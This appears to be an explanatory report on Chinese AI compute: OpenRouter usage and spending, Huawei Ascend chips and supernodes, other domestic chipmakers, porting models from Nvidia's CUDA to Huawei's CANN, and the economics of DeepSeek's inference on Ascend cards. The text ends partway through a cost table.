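Chinese models earn much less on OpenRouter than their token counts suggest. The platform also publishes how developers divide their spending among models for different tasks. Software work is the largest category in 刘's report of 23 November, with 40.2% of all spending. Writing code, one part of that work, accounts for 16.2% of all spending. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending on code writing, and Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10.1%. V4.1-Flash-1017, the most-used model on OpenRouter, was sixth with 5.2%.

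V4.1-Flash-1017 handled about nine times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.5 that week, but developers spent about four times as much on Claude for coding. If coding made up the same share of both models' tokens, developers paid nearly 40 times as much per token for Claude. The real ratio may differ, since developers probably choose the two models for different kinds of work. A week later, seven of the ten models with the highest spending on coding were foreign and three were Chinese, the reverse of the top ten by tokens.

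Token counts are also a poor measure of computing power. A prompt token counts in full even if the chips do little work because its results come from the KV cache. This matters most for agents. An agent that sends a 100,000-token history to the model at each of 20 steps adds about 2 million tokens to the ranking, but after the first step the model may need to reprocess little of that text.

DeepSeek's prices give an idea of what this means for a record week. V4.1-Flash-1017 handled 100 trillion tokens from 23 to 29 November. Suppose that 90% were cached input, 8% uncached input and 2% output. At the off-peak prices for V4.1 Flash that Yotta Labs lists, they would cost:

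90 trillion × $0.003 per million = $0.27 million

8 trillion × $0.15 per million = $1.2 million

2 trillion × $0.60 per million = $1.2 million

The total is about $2.7 million for the week, or $140 million a year. Cached tokens would make up 90% of the count but only a tenth of the bill. The proportions in this example are guesses, and changing them changes the result a lot. With no caching and the same 2% of output, the bill for the week would be almost $16 million. One can't convert the OpenRouter figures into revenue or a number of chips without knowing the mix of cached, uncached and output tokens.

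### Which chips run the models

OpenRouter's ranking has one figure for each model, whatever hardware it runs on. The developer of a closed model controls where it runs, but many companies can host an open-weight model and sell access to it. A US customer that doesn't want to send data to China can use a host elsewhere, which would most likely run the model on Nvidia GPUs. The customer's tokens would still count towards the total for Chinese models.

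The 15 October outage also cut off access to DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter, which suggests that DeepSeek's own servers handled much of that traffic at the time. But DeepSeek released the version that now leads the ranking two days later, and other hosts may have taken on more of the traffic since. The outage doesn't show whether the failed servers used Nvidia or Huawei chips.

Use of V4.1-Flash-1017 on OpenRouter rose by 54% in the second week after the limits on free chat began, from 65 trillion to 100 trillion tokens, despite the shortage of computing power. DeepSeek may have moved chips from free users to paying ones, or other hosts may have absorbed the growth. Most of the extra tokens may have been cached ones that needed little computation, or DeepSeek may have brought more Huawei chips into service. Only the last explanation would make the increase a sign of less reliance on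 US GPUs, and the token count is compatible with all four.

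## Which Chinese chips can take the place of Nvidia's?

Huawei's Ascend chips are the closest Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's. Its newest chip for generating answers, the Ascend 950DT, is faster than the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia made for China. The 950DT has most of the H200's memory speed but only about half its calculating speed, and it falls far short of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei makes up part of the difference by joining hundreds of chips into one machine. Cambricon and several smaller companies also sell AI chips, and Alibaba and Baidu design their own.

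### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. Its main AI chip in 2025 was the 910C, which combines two processor dies and eight stacks of memory in one package. In 2026 Huawei released the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the 950PR is for recommendation systems and for reading prompts, work that needs a lot of calculation but less memory speed. The 950DT has faster memory and is for writing answers and training models.

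A shortage of HBM probably influenced this split. Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT by using slower memory for prompts. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost HBM of its own design, but the research group Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the kind of memory used in phones. In a purported photo of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor for HBM. The 950PR's memory is also half as fast as the 910C's.

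Both versions have moved beyond announcements. The Atlas 350, a card with a 950PR chip, went on sale on 20 March 2026, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a compilation of Huawei's published specifications. In September Huawei said that machines linking many Ascend 950s had entered commercial use. Its cloud division planned to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that the service opened to foreign customers on 30 November.

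The table compares these chips with three of Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 figures come from Huawei's product pages and Lockwood, and most of the 910C figures come from *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* in Tom's Hardware. Most of the rest come from Nvidia's specifications. The power figures are not all comparable, because those for the 910C and 950DT include each chip's share of the power used by the surrounding machine. The 910C's power figure is based on a 2025 estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

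| Chip | Can Chinese companies buy it? | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed, both directions | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Yes | about 1,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 784 GB/s | about 1,460 W with share of machine |
| Ascend 950PR | Yes | 804–919 | 112–128 GB | 1.4–1.6 TB/s | up to 2,016 GB/s | under 600 W as a card |
| Ascend 950DT | Yes | 804–1,034 | 96–144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | up to 2,016 GB/s | about 1,560 W with share of cabinet |
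| Nvidia H20 | With a US licence | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 W |
| Nvidia H200 | Approved buyers only, no current shipments | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia B300 | No | about 4,500 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | up to 1,400 W |

On paper, the 950DT can fully replace the H20. It has at least as much memory, the same memory bandwidth and about three times the computing speed. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, it could generate answers 83% as fast as an H200. It would process long prompts, a task that depends more on computing speed, only about half as fast as an H200.

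The B300 is well ahead of both. It performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 2 quadrillion for the 950DT, and has twice the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI points out that the two chips may offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, based on a price of $40,000 for the B300 and its own assumption of $20,000 for the 950DT. Epoch also expects the performance gap to be wider in actual use than in the specifications, because Nvidia's more mature software leaves its chips idle less often.

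By some measures the 950 is slower than the chip it replaces. Xu said a machine with 384 of the older 910Cs could perform 300 quadrillion operations per second, or about 0.78 quadrillion per chip. This appears to be the 16-bit speed, since it is half the 910C's 8-bit speed. The fastest 950DT reaches 0.55 quadrillion at 16 bits, and it is slower at 8 bits too. According to Epoch AI, the 950 is slower because Huawei reduced each of the two processor dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and Huawei now depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whereas TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies.

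The 950 has faster links than the 910C and works directly with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers. The 910C can calculate with 8-bit integers but has no circuits for the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek used to train V3. A company gains most from the 950 if its models can run with 4-bit numbers.

The 950DTs in Huawei's current products are also slower than the version Xu announced. Chipmakers often sell processors with some cores switched off, partly because a defect in one core would otherwise make the whole chip useless. Huawei lists the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 working cores. Its product page for a 64-chip cabinet lists 58.8 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.92 quadrillion per chip, which matches the 32-core version. The chips in Huawei's air-cooled eight-chip server reach 0.80 quadrillion each, which matches the 28-core version. Both products have 96 GB of memory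 per chip, while Xu had promised 144 GB.

### How a supernode makes up for weaker chips

In an ordinary AI server, eight chips exchange data over fast links and use a much slower network to reach other servers. A supernode extends the fast links to many servers, so that software can treat all their chips almost as one machine. This combines the chips' computing power and memory. Spreading a model's parameters over more chips leaves each chip with less data to fetch for every new token and more room for the KV cache. The fast links also suit mixture-of-experts models, which send data between chips at every layer.

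*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* is Huawei's first detailed account of such a machine. Huawei engineers wrote it in June 2025 with colleagues from SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers. CloudMatrix384 has 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 ordinary processors. These occupy 12 racks, and four more racks contain only network switches.

Each of its 48 servers has eight AI chips and seven switch chips, and the switch chips connect to a second layer of switches. Each second-layer switch chip has 48 ports, one for each server, so this two-layer network can connect at most 48 × 8 = 384 AI chips. Within that limit, all the AI chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Moving data between servers reduces the speed by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

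The engineers tested the machine with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as V3. They used 256 of the 384 chips. Six groups of 16 processed prompts, and the other 160 generated answers. Each chip has two dies, so the engineers had 320 dies for generating answers and put one expert on each: the model's 256 specialised experts, 32 extra copies of these to spread the load, and 32 copies of an expert that every token uses. When DeepSeek ran the same kind of model on groups of 144 H800s, each GPU had to hold three experts.

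The paper compares the results with DeepSeek's own figures and with a test of SGLang, open-source software for running models, on Nvidia's H100. This table gives them in tokens per second per chip:

| System | Reading prompts | Writing answers |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384, Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| SGLang, Nvidia H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| DeepSeek's test, Nvidia H800 | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| DeepSeek's public service, Nvidia H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 |

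The best comparison is with SGLang, because both sets of figures come from tests with similar prompts. The Ascend chip was about 10% slower at both tasks, though it handled fewer conversations at once when it wrote answers. DeepSeek's public service was slower than either, but that figure is an average over real traffic, which is less regular than a test. The paper's headline figure for reading prompts, 6,688 tokens per second, is a projection that assumes every expert has the same amount of work. The same assumption gives 7,417 for SGLang.

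The engineers emphasise how many tokens CloudMatrix384 processed per unit of computing speed. When reading prompts, its measured result was below DeepSeek's on the H800, and only its projected result beat all the Nvidia systems. It beat them all when writing answers, but this is weak evidence that the system is better, because memory usually limits the speed of writing. The 910C has nearly the same memory bandwidth as an H100, so it should write about as fast despite computing more slowly, and dividing by computing speed then gives it a higher score.

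CloudMatrix384 had a clearer advantage in the links between processors. With a model's experts spread over 256 processors, sending tokens to the experts took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix384 and 194 on H800s. Collecting the results took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix384 and 360 on H800s.

In the test, each chip also produced less in total when it had to respond faster. At about 50 milliseconds per token, it handled 96 conversations at once and generated 1,943 tokens per second across them. When the engineers required each token within 15 milliseconds, it could handle only eight conversations, and its total fell to 538 tokens per second. A company that wanted such fast answers would need 3.6 times as many chips for the same traffic.

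In September 2025, Xu said that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these machines for over 20 customers. A year later, Huawei said at a conference that the total was above 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each had the full 384 chips, 1,000 machines would contain 384,000. These deployment totals don't show how heavily customers use the machines.

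### Larger supernodes, announced and available

CloudMatrix384's successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD (Huawei's product name for a supernode), uses the 950DT. Xu said it would have up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and be available in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei's product page lists it with 64 or 1,024 chips.

The smaller size fits how Huawei builds the network. According to Epoch AI, the design links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups through another layer of switches. The largest version on the product page is one 1,024-chip group.

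Xu said that Huawei's full machine would have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144, which Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026. By his figures, a machine with 1,024 chips would have only about 80% of the NVL144's computing power, despite having seven times as many processors.

Huawei has announced its next generation of chips but has not yet released them. It plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of its original schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter. It has also shown a supernode with 4,096 Ascend 960s that would perform 8 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, matching the Atlas 950, which has 8,192 chips. The Ascend 970 is due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects it to be the first Ascend chip to approach the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

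### What joining more chips costs

CloudMatrix384's most obvious drawback is its electricity use. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that it used about 559 kilowatts, roughly four times as much as Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 system, for 1.7 times the computing speed.

The Ascend 950 is still much less energy-efficient than Nvidia's B300. A cabinet of 64 Ascend chips performs 114 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and, according to Huawei, uses about 100 kilowatts. Based on Epoch's figure for the B300, a rack of 72 would perform about 970 quadrillion, using roughly 140 kilowatts. Nvidia's rack therefore does around six times as much calculation with the same amount of electricity. A Chinese company that can't buy B300s may still be better off paying more for electricity than having too few chips.

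The network becomes harder to build as a supernode grows. Xu said copper cables could connect at most two cabinets, so larger machines need optical cables and modules that convert electrical signals to light and back. These modules use a lot of power. For the Ascend 960 supernode, Huawei has designed larger optical units that sit close to the chips, and it says 5,500 of them save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips.

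The new units replace 40,000 conventional modules according to TechNode, or 48,000 according to Lockwood. Lockwood's figure fits the data rates better. Each new unit carries 7.2 terabits per second and each conventional module 0.8, so 5,500 new units have about the same capacity as 49,500 conventional ones.

All 384 chips in CloudMatrix384 can use their full link speed at the same time, but Epoch AI writes that Huawei can't achieve this with thousands of chips. In the larger machines, data for a distant chip passes through several shared connections, any of which may be congested, so the software has to keep the busiest exchanges between neighbouring chips. Huawei's figure for link speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and another chip may receive it more slowly. Epoch considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but notes that the company hasn't published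 the network measurements needed for a proper comparison.

Adding parts also makes failures more frequent. If 1% of optical modules failed each year, a machine with 48,000 of them would have a failure about every 18 hours. Xu acknowledged that optical cables had been too unreliable for machines of this size. To address this, Huawei detects a fault within about 100 nanoseconds and switches to another optical path, so that the program running on the chips isn't interrupted. Xu said that this and new components had made the optical connections 100 times more reliable. For the Ascend 960 supernode, Huawei promises 99.8% availability, which still allows 17.5 hours of downtime a year.

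Lockwood lists a 384-chip system at $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip including its share of the network. Whether that is good value depends on what the buyer runs. A small model that fits on a few chips gains little from hundreds of fast connections and could run on separate servers or cards such as the Atlas 350.

### Cambricon and the smaller chipmakers

Cambricon, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is Huawei's best-known domestic rival in AI chips. Huawei was once its most important customer and used Cambricon's designs in a 2017 phone processor, until Huawei developed its own. Cambricon then turned to data centres. Its 2022 MLU370-X8 card had 48 GB of LPDDR5 memory with a bandwidth of 614 GB/s, less than a fifth of the Ascend 910C's. Its later Siyuan 590 is a more powerful chip for large language models.

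Cambricon's sales show that Chinese companies buy these chips in large quantities. The company reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan (about $400 million) for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. But Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that ByteDance accounted for more than half of Cambricon's orders.

ByteDance and other internet companies have a commercial reason to avoid relying entirely on Huawei, whose cloud division competes with theirs. Cambricon has no comparable cloud business, but it can't offer a complete system on Huawei's scale, with its own processors, switches and optical equipment.

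Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren make GPUs closer in design to Nvidia's, which can make existing programs easier to move to them. All three companies went public between December 2025 and January 2026. There is much less evidence that their chips can replace Nvidia's in large AI services, and none of the three has described a deployment comparable to Huawei's 1,000 supernodes.

### Why internet companies design their own chips

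A company that designs its own chips pays a large sum once and then saves money on each chip. Suppose that the design and its software cost $500 million, that a comparable chip from another supplier costs $20,000, and that the company can have its own made for $12,000. It breaks even after

$500 million ÷ ($20,000 − $12,000) = 62,500 chips

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why in-house chips make sense mainly for very large companies with steady work. Search, advertising and product recommendations need similar calculations billions of times a day, and demand for them is fairly predictable. Designers can leave out circuits that this work doesn't need and choose the amount of memory that suits it. In-house chips also give the company some protection against export controls and a stronger position in negotiations with Huawei or Nvidia.

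A company that designs a chip for a single product gives up flexibility, because a chip takes years to design and stays in use for several more, while the models may change within months. Huawei, for example, began designing CloudMatrix384 before mixture-of-experts models were common, and the machine's fast network happened to suit them. It was less lucky with number formats, and engineers had to convert DeepSeek-R1 to 8-bit integers for the 910C. If a chip turns out to suit new models poorly, a cloud company that sells chips to many customers can find other work for it, but a company that designed it for one product may not be able to.

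In-house chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI expects Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Biren to compete with Huawei for a growing share of the supply.

### Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba set up its chip subsidiary, T-Head, in 2018. Its first AI chip, the Hanguang 800 of 2019, was typical of chips designed for steady workloads. Alibaba used it for inference in image search and other shopping services. The company said the chip cut the time needed to sort the billion product images that merchants uploaded to its Taobao marketplace each day from an hour to five minutes.

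T-Head's newer chip, which it calls a PPU, is designed for a wider range of work, including large language models. Chinese state television showed its specifications in September 2025: 96 GB of HBM, 700 GB/s links and 400 watts of power use. These are close to the H20's, but they don't include computing speed. In January 2026, T-Head listed the chip on its website as the Zhenwu 810E.

Alibaba also supplies the chip to other companies. The state television report showed a China Unicom telecoms data centre in Qinghai with 16,384 T-Head chips, about 72% of the 22,832 AI chips contracted for the site. Alibaba said in January 2026 that its cloud division had several clusters with more than 10,000 Zhenwu chips each and that over 400 customers had used them. Most outside customers rent the chips through Alibaba's cloud, so Alibaba can run other companies' work on them when its own needs change.

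Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, has developed its Kunlun chips since the 2010s and first used them for its own services, including search. In April 2025, its chief executive, Robin Li, said the company had switched on a cluster of 30,000 third-generation Kunlun P800 chips that could train several large models at once. Baidu's figure is for the whole cluster, and a single training job may use fewer chips.

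Baidu also sells Kunlun chips through its subsidiary Kunlunxin. In August 2025, suppliers of servers with Kunlun chips won orders worth more than 1 billion yuan from China Mobile. In January 2026, Kunlunxin filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong. It has to find customers beyond Baidu to attract outside investors, so it is becoming more like Cambricon.

In November 2025 Baidu announced two newer chips, which split inference and training in the same way as Huawei's: the M100, for inference, planned for early 2026, and the M300, for both training and inference, planned for early 2027. It also announced supernodes for 2026 with 256 and 512 of its older P800 chips. Those would be similar in size to CloudMatrix384 and much smaller than the machines Huawei has announced since.

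### ByteDance and Tencent

There is less solid information about ByteDance. Reuters reported in February 2026 that it was developing an inference chip, was in talks with Samsung to manufacture it, and wanted to make at least 100,000 that year. ByteDance said the information about its chip project was inaccurate but didn't specify what was wrong. The company would have good reason to design an inference chip, since it runs short-video recommendations and a very popular chatbot. But the production target came from unnamed sources and doesn't show that ByteDance has a working chip, and the company's large orders from Cambricon and Nvidia show that it still relies on other suppliers.

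In 2021, Tencent announced Zixiao, an inference chip intended for images, speech and recommendations, well before large language models became a major part of its work. For larger AI chips, Tencent has mostly worked through Enflame, a Shanghai chipmaker in which it is a major shareholder. Enflame's listing documents show that Tencent accounted for about 72% of its sales in the first nine months of 2025. This relationship gives Tencent some influence over the chips' design without the full cost of developing them, and Enflame can still sell them to others.

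## How are models moved from Nvidia's software to Huawei's?

A company that moves a finished model from Nvidia's GPUs to Huawei's Ascend chips can keep the model's parameters, but it has to replace or adapt much of the software that runs it. Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). DeepSeek has adapted its V4.1 Flash model to run on CANN, and on 1 December 2026 it published the core of the code with figures from two hours of live traffic.

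DeepSeek calculates that an Ascend card brings in about 37% as much revenue per hour as a competing card, probably one from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. DeepSeek has not disclosed how much of its traffic runs on Ascend.

### What has to change

The software that runs a model has several layers. A framework, such as PyTorch or vLLM, defines the model's structure and controls the order of computation. It calls kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A compiler translates the kernels into the chip's own instructions, and a communication library moves data between chips.

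| Part | Nvidia | Huawei | Work when a model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, vLLM | The same, with Huawei plug-ins | Little for common models |
| Kernel language | CUDA C++ | Ascend C | Rewrite any custom kernels |
| Compiler | NVCC | BiSheng | Recompile and fix what fails |
| Ready-made kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's operator libraries | Find equivalents and fill gaps |
| Communication | NCCL | HCCL | Retune for a different network |
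| Number formats | 8-bit and 4-bit floating point on recent chips | The same on the 950, but not on the 910C | Convert parameters if necessary and check accuracy |

The framework is the easiest part to move. Huawei engineer Hu Ting said in December that the company had contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). A plug-in lets Huawei maintain the code for its chips separately and lets users keep the rest of vLLM as it is.

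Custom kernels take much more work. A model that uses only standard operations can run on the kernels Huawei supplies. But DeepSeek often changes the design of its models, and a new kind of attention has no ready-made kernel for either company's chips.

Communication code also depends on the hardware. The routines that DeepSeek tailored to the H800 for V3 are of little use on a Huawei supernode because its network is different. For V4, released in April 2026, DeepSeek tested its method of spreading the model's experts across many chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, according to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026).

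Older Ascend chips couldn't use DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit floating-point parameters directly, so Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance's 2025 guide, *Deploy DeepSeek‑V3 on Ascend*, includes a step for converting them to 16 bits. This doubles the memory needed to store the model's 671 billion parameters, from about 0.67 to 1.34 terabytes.

After such a conversion, engineers have to check that the model's answers are as good as before. AISBench's *Evaluating DeepSeek-R1’s Mathematical Capabilities Based on Ascend 800I-A2* describes one check on an older Ascend server. The testers aimed to come within one question of DeepSeek's published score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and within 0.5% on a set of 500 problems. AIME has 30 questions, so one question is 3.3 percentage points. A test like this would catch a serious error but could miss a small loss of quality.

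Huawei and DeepSeek now do much of this work before a model comes out. V3 came out in December 2024 and, according to the guide, reached Huawei's Ascend community on 4 February 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had optimisations for CANN on the day of its release in September 2025. According to the South China Morning Post, Huawei presented its work on V4 within hours of that model's release and said its whole line of Ascend supernodes was "fully adapted" to run it.

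### Attention on a GPU and on an Ascend chip

Attention is the operation with which a model looks back at the earlier tokens of a text. For each earlier token *i*, the KV cache holds a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*, both lists of numbers. The current token has a query *q* of length *d*. The chip calculates:

score: sᵢ = q · kᵢ ÷ √d

weight: wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

result: w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

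The first and last steps multiply large tables, and the middle step takes exponentials and divides. A simple program writes all the scores to the chip's main memory and reads them back for the next step, which is slow. Fast kernels instead split the cache into blocks. They finish all three steps for one block while its data is still inside the processor, and keep a running total that they correct as each new block arrives.

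In CUDA, a programmer writes code for a group of threads that run together on one of the GPU's many processors. The threads copy a block of data from main memory into the processor's small shared memory. Special circuits called tensor cores do the multiplications, and the same processor's ordinary units do the exponentials. The programmer arranges for the next block to load during these calculations.

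An Ascend chip divides the work differently, with "cube" cores that multiply tables and "vector" cores that compute the exponentials. Each kind has its own buffers, and the kernel has to specify when data moves between them and when each core may start. For good speed, the cube cores should multiply the next block while the vector cores work on the current one. The buffers also differ in size from Nvidia's, so the best block size changes. Cube cores work best with tables stored as small squares rather than row by row. For CloudMatrix384, Huawei's engineers stored the KV cache that way from the start to avoid rearranging it at every step.

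The formula is therefore the same on both chips, but very little of a fast CUDA kernel's code carries over. DeepSeek's attention kernels, FlashMLA, show what careful rewriting can achieve. They are sparse, meaning that they read only selected tokens from the cache. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, a report from the 21st Century Business Herald, gives their speeds in trillions of operations per second:

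| Task | Nvidia B200 | Ascend 950 | Ascend as share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 1,350 | 425 | 31% |
| Writing answers | 1,024 | 372 | 36% |

After an update in late November, the Ascend kernels used 98.5% of the chip's computing capacity for prompts and 86.1% for answers. Both figures imply a peak of about 432 trillion operations per second, close to the 16-bit speed of the slower Ascend 950 versions. Nvidia lists a 16-bit peak of roughly 2,250 trillion for the B200, so the same operation uses only about 60% of that chip's capacity for prompts and 46% for answers. Better software may still make this operation faster on the B200, but could hardly do so on Ascend.

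### What TileLang saves

Few companies have the resources to write every kernel twice by hand. TileLang, an open-source language based on Python, lets a programmer describe an operation as steps on tiles, the small blocks into which a kernel divides its tables. The steps might be to copy a tile, multiply it by another, take exponentials and add up the result. The compiler then produces code for Nvidia or Ascend chips, choosing most of the details, such as where on the chip to put each tile and how to divide the work among threads or cores.

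The programmer saves work mainly by writing and checking the mathematics only once. This also makes it easier to try new model designs on both kinds of chip. But the best tile size depends on the chip, and a compiler doesn't always find the fastest schedule, so the most heavily used kernels still need separate tuning for each chip.

DeepSeek uses both approaches. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it had worked with Huawei on programming tools for Ascend, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). It published six components, including a version of TileLang for the Ascend 950 and libraries for matrix multiplication, sparse attention and communication between experts. 赵 reports that each had a counterpart DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia's chips. By late November, the communication library reached 90 to 95% of the hardware's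 maximum speed on groups of 8 to 32 cards.

### DeepInfer

DeepSeek runs its models for users with a framework called DeepInfer. The company published it on 20 October 2026 with support for Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). The Nvidia chips on its hardware list are SM100 GPUs (the B200 and GB200), and the Huawei chip is the Ascend 950. At first DeepInfer supported only V4.1-Flash-1017, but DeepSeek plans to add later models.

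DeepSeek uses separate machines for the two stages of inference. Ordinary eight-card machines process prompts, and supernodes of 64 to 128 cards generate the answers, according to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* (2026). Software adjusts the number of machines at each stage as traffic changes. DeepInfer also prepares the next batch of requests while the chip is working on the current one, so the chip spends less time idle.

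According to DeepSeek's October report, the company keeps the main KV cache for three days for agents and seven days for chatbot conversations. Its November limits stopped free users from continuing chats that had been idle for the same two periods. This suggests that DeepSeek blocks a conversation at about the time it deletes the cache.

刘 (2026) reported in *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本* that one DeepSeek cluster processed 155 trillion tokens a day in October and brought in $38 per card-hour at off-peak prices. The cluster processed more tokens in a day than DeepSeek's leading model did on OpenRouter in its record week at the end of November.

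### The Ascend code and DeepSeek's live traffic

The December release added the code that DeepSeek had optimised for the Ascend 950. This code covers kernels, communication, memory management and task scheduling, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Its Apache 2.0 licence lets other companies use and change it freely. 钛媒体's *华强北B300整机喊到2400万元前夜，DeepSeek摊开了国产推理算力的经济账* reports that Ascend and Nvidia chips now share one codebase, and that developers choose between them by changing a setting.

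DeepSeek said that the system had handled large-scale user traffic for V4.1 Flash in production. It added that its own business had proved that Chinese chips could provide inference to the highest standards, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). From 4 to 6 p.m. on 1 December, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second. Users would notice little difference from the competing card, which began answering in 205 milliseconds.

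DeepSeek may have thousands of Ascend cards in service, but a few hundred could be enough to serve "large-scale" traffic. Its figures imply that 128 cards at 80% load could process about 6.4 trillion tokens a day, because 97.2% of the input came from the cache. At that rate, fewer than 300 cards could have handled all 100 trillion tokens that V4.1-Flash-1017 processed on OpenRouter in its record week.

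*딥시크·미니맥스 화웨이 어센드로 대형 모델 서비스…시간당 매출은 블랙웰의 37%* (송, 2026) qualifies the claim about production. It cites the technology site Neoteo, which checked the repository and found that the published version is for offline inference. That version processes a batch of prompts supplied in advance rather than answering users' requests as they arrive. The repository leaves out the KV cache system, the separation of reading and writing, and the software that balances load between copies of the model.

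That description is accurate. 刘 reported the same omissions in October. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute in Beijing, confirmed in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that DeepSeek had still not published all of the missing parts in December. The omissions don't contradict DeepSeek's statement about live traffic, because DeepSeek has those parts and runs them itself.

The omission matters more to anyone who wants to repeat DeepSeek's results. The chips process only 2.8% of the input because the other 97.2% is in the cache. A company that ran the downloaded code without a cache would need about 36 times as much computation to process the same input.

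### Where the 37% comes from

The comparison comes from a table that DeepSeek published with the December code. It lists revenue of 117.9 yuan per card-hour for the Ascend 950DT and 318.1 yuan for an unnamed "competing product". 赵 inferred that this was Nvidia's B200 or GB200, since DeepInfer supports those chips and the attention speeds show a similar ratio. On 6 December, 송 reported the figures in dollars ($17.60 and $47.50), taking them from the site Crypto Briefing, and called the competing product simply "Blackwell". The identification is probably right, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it.

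HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) reproduces more of the table:

| Per card | Ascend 950DT | Competing product | Ascend as share of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, tokens per second | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Writing answers, tokens per second | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Revenue per hour, off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

The revenue is a calculation, with tokens multiplied by API prices. 大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, a technology commentary, worked out the part for reading prompts. An Ascend card can process 93.7 million new input tokens an hour. Those are 2.8% of the input, so users also send about 3.25 billion tokens that are already in the cache:

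new input: 93.7 million × 1 yuan per million = 93.7 yuan

cached input: 3,250 million × 0.02 yuan per million = 65 yuan

A card that reads prompts therefore brings in about 159 yuan an hour at full load. By the same method, a card that writes answers brings in 107 yuan at about 4 yuan per million output tokens. At the 80% load DeepSeek assumed, these figures fall to 127 and 85 yuan. DeepSeek's average of 117.9 yuan fits if about 78% of the cards read prompts and 22% write answers. For the competing product, the same calculation gives about 65% and 35%. This agrees with 钛媒体's point that DeepSeek used different ratios of cards in the two systems.

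The two hours fell in DeepSeek's peak period, when its prices are twice as high. At peak prices, both revenue figures would double and the 37% would stay the same.

Profit depends on what the cards cost as well as the revenue each one earns. An Ascend card is the better investment if its total cost is less than 37% of the rival's. Electricity barely affects this, because at 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a 950DT with its share of the cabinet uses about 0.8 yuan of power an hour.

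The purchase price matters much more, and Nvidia's prices in China are now very high. On 2 December a dealer in Shenzhen told 钛媒体 that a server with eight B300s cost 24 million yuan in China. The head of a Chinese chipmaker said the same server cost under 5 million yuan abroad. Neither source is named, and the chipmaker benefits if buyers think Nvidia's chips are expensive. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000, or about 133,000 yuan, for the 950DT chip alone, so the table also shows the result if the rest of the machine doubles that cost. The table uses DeepSeek's revenue figure for the rival as an approximation for the B300.

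| Card | Price per card | Days of revenue to cover the price |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, chip only | 133,000 yuan | 47 |
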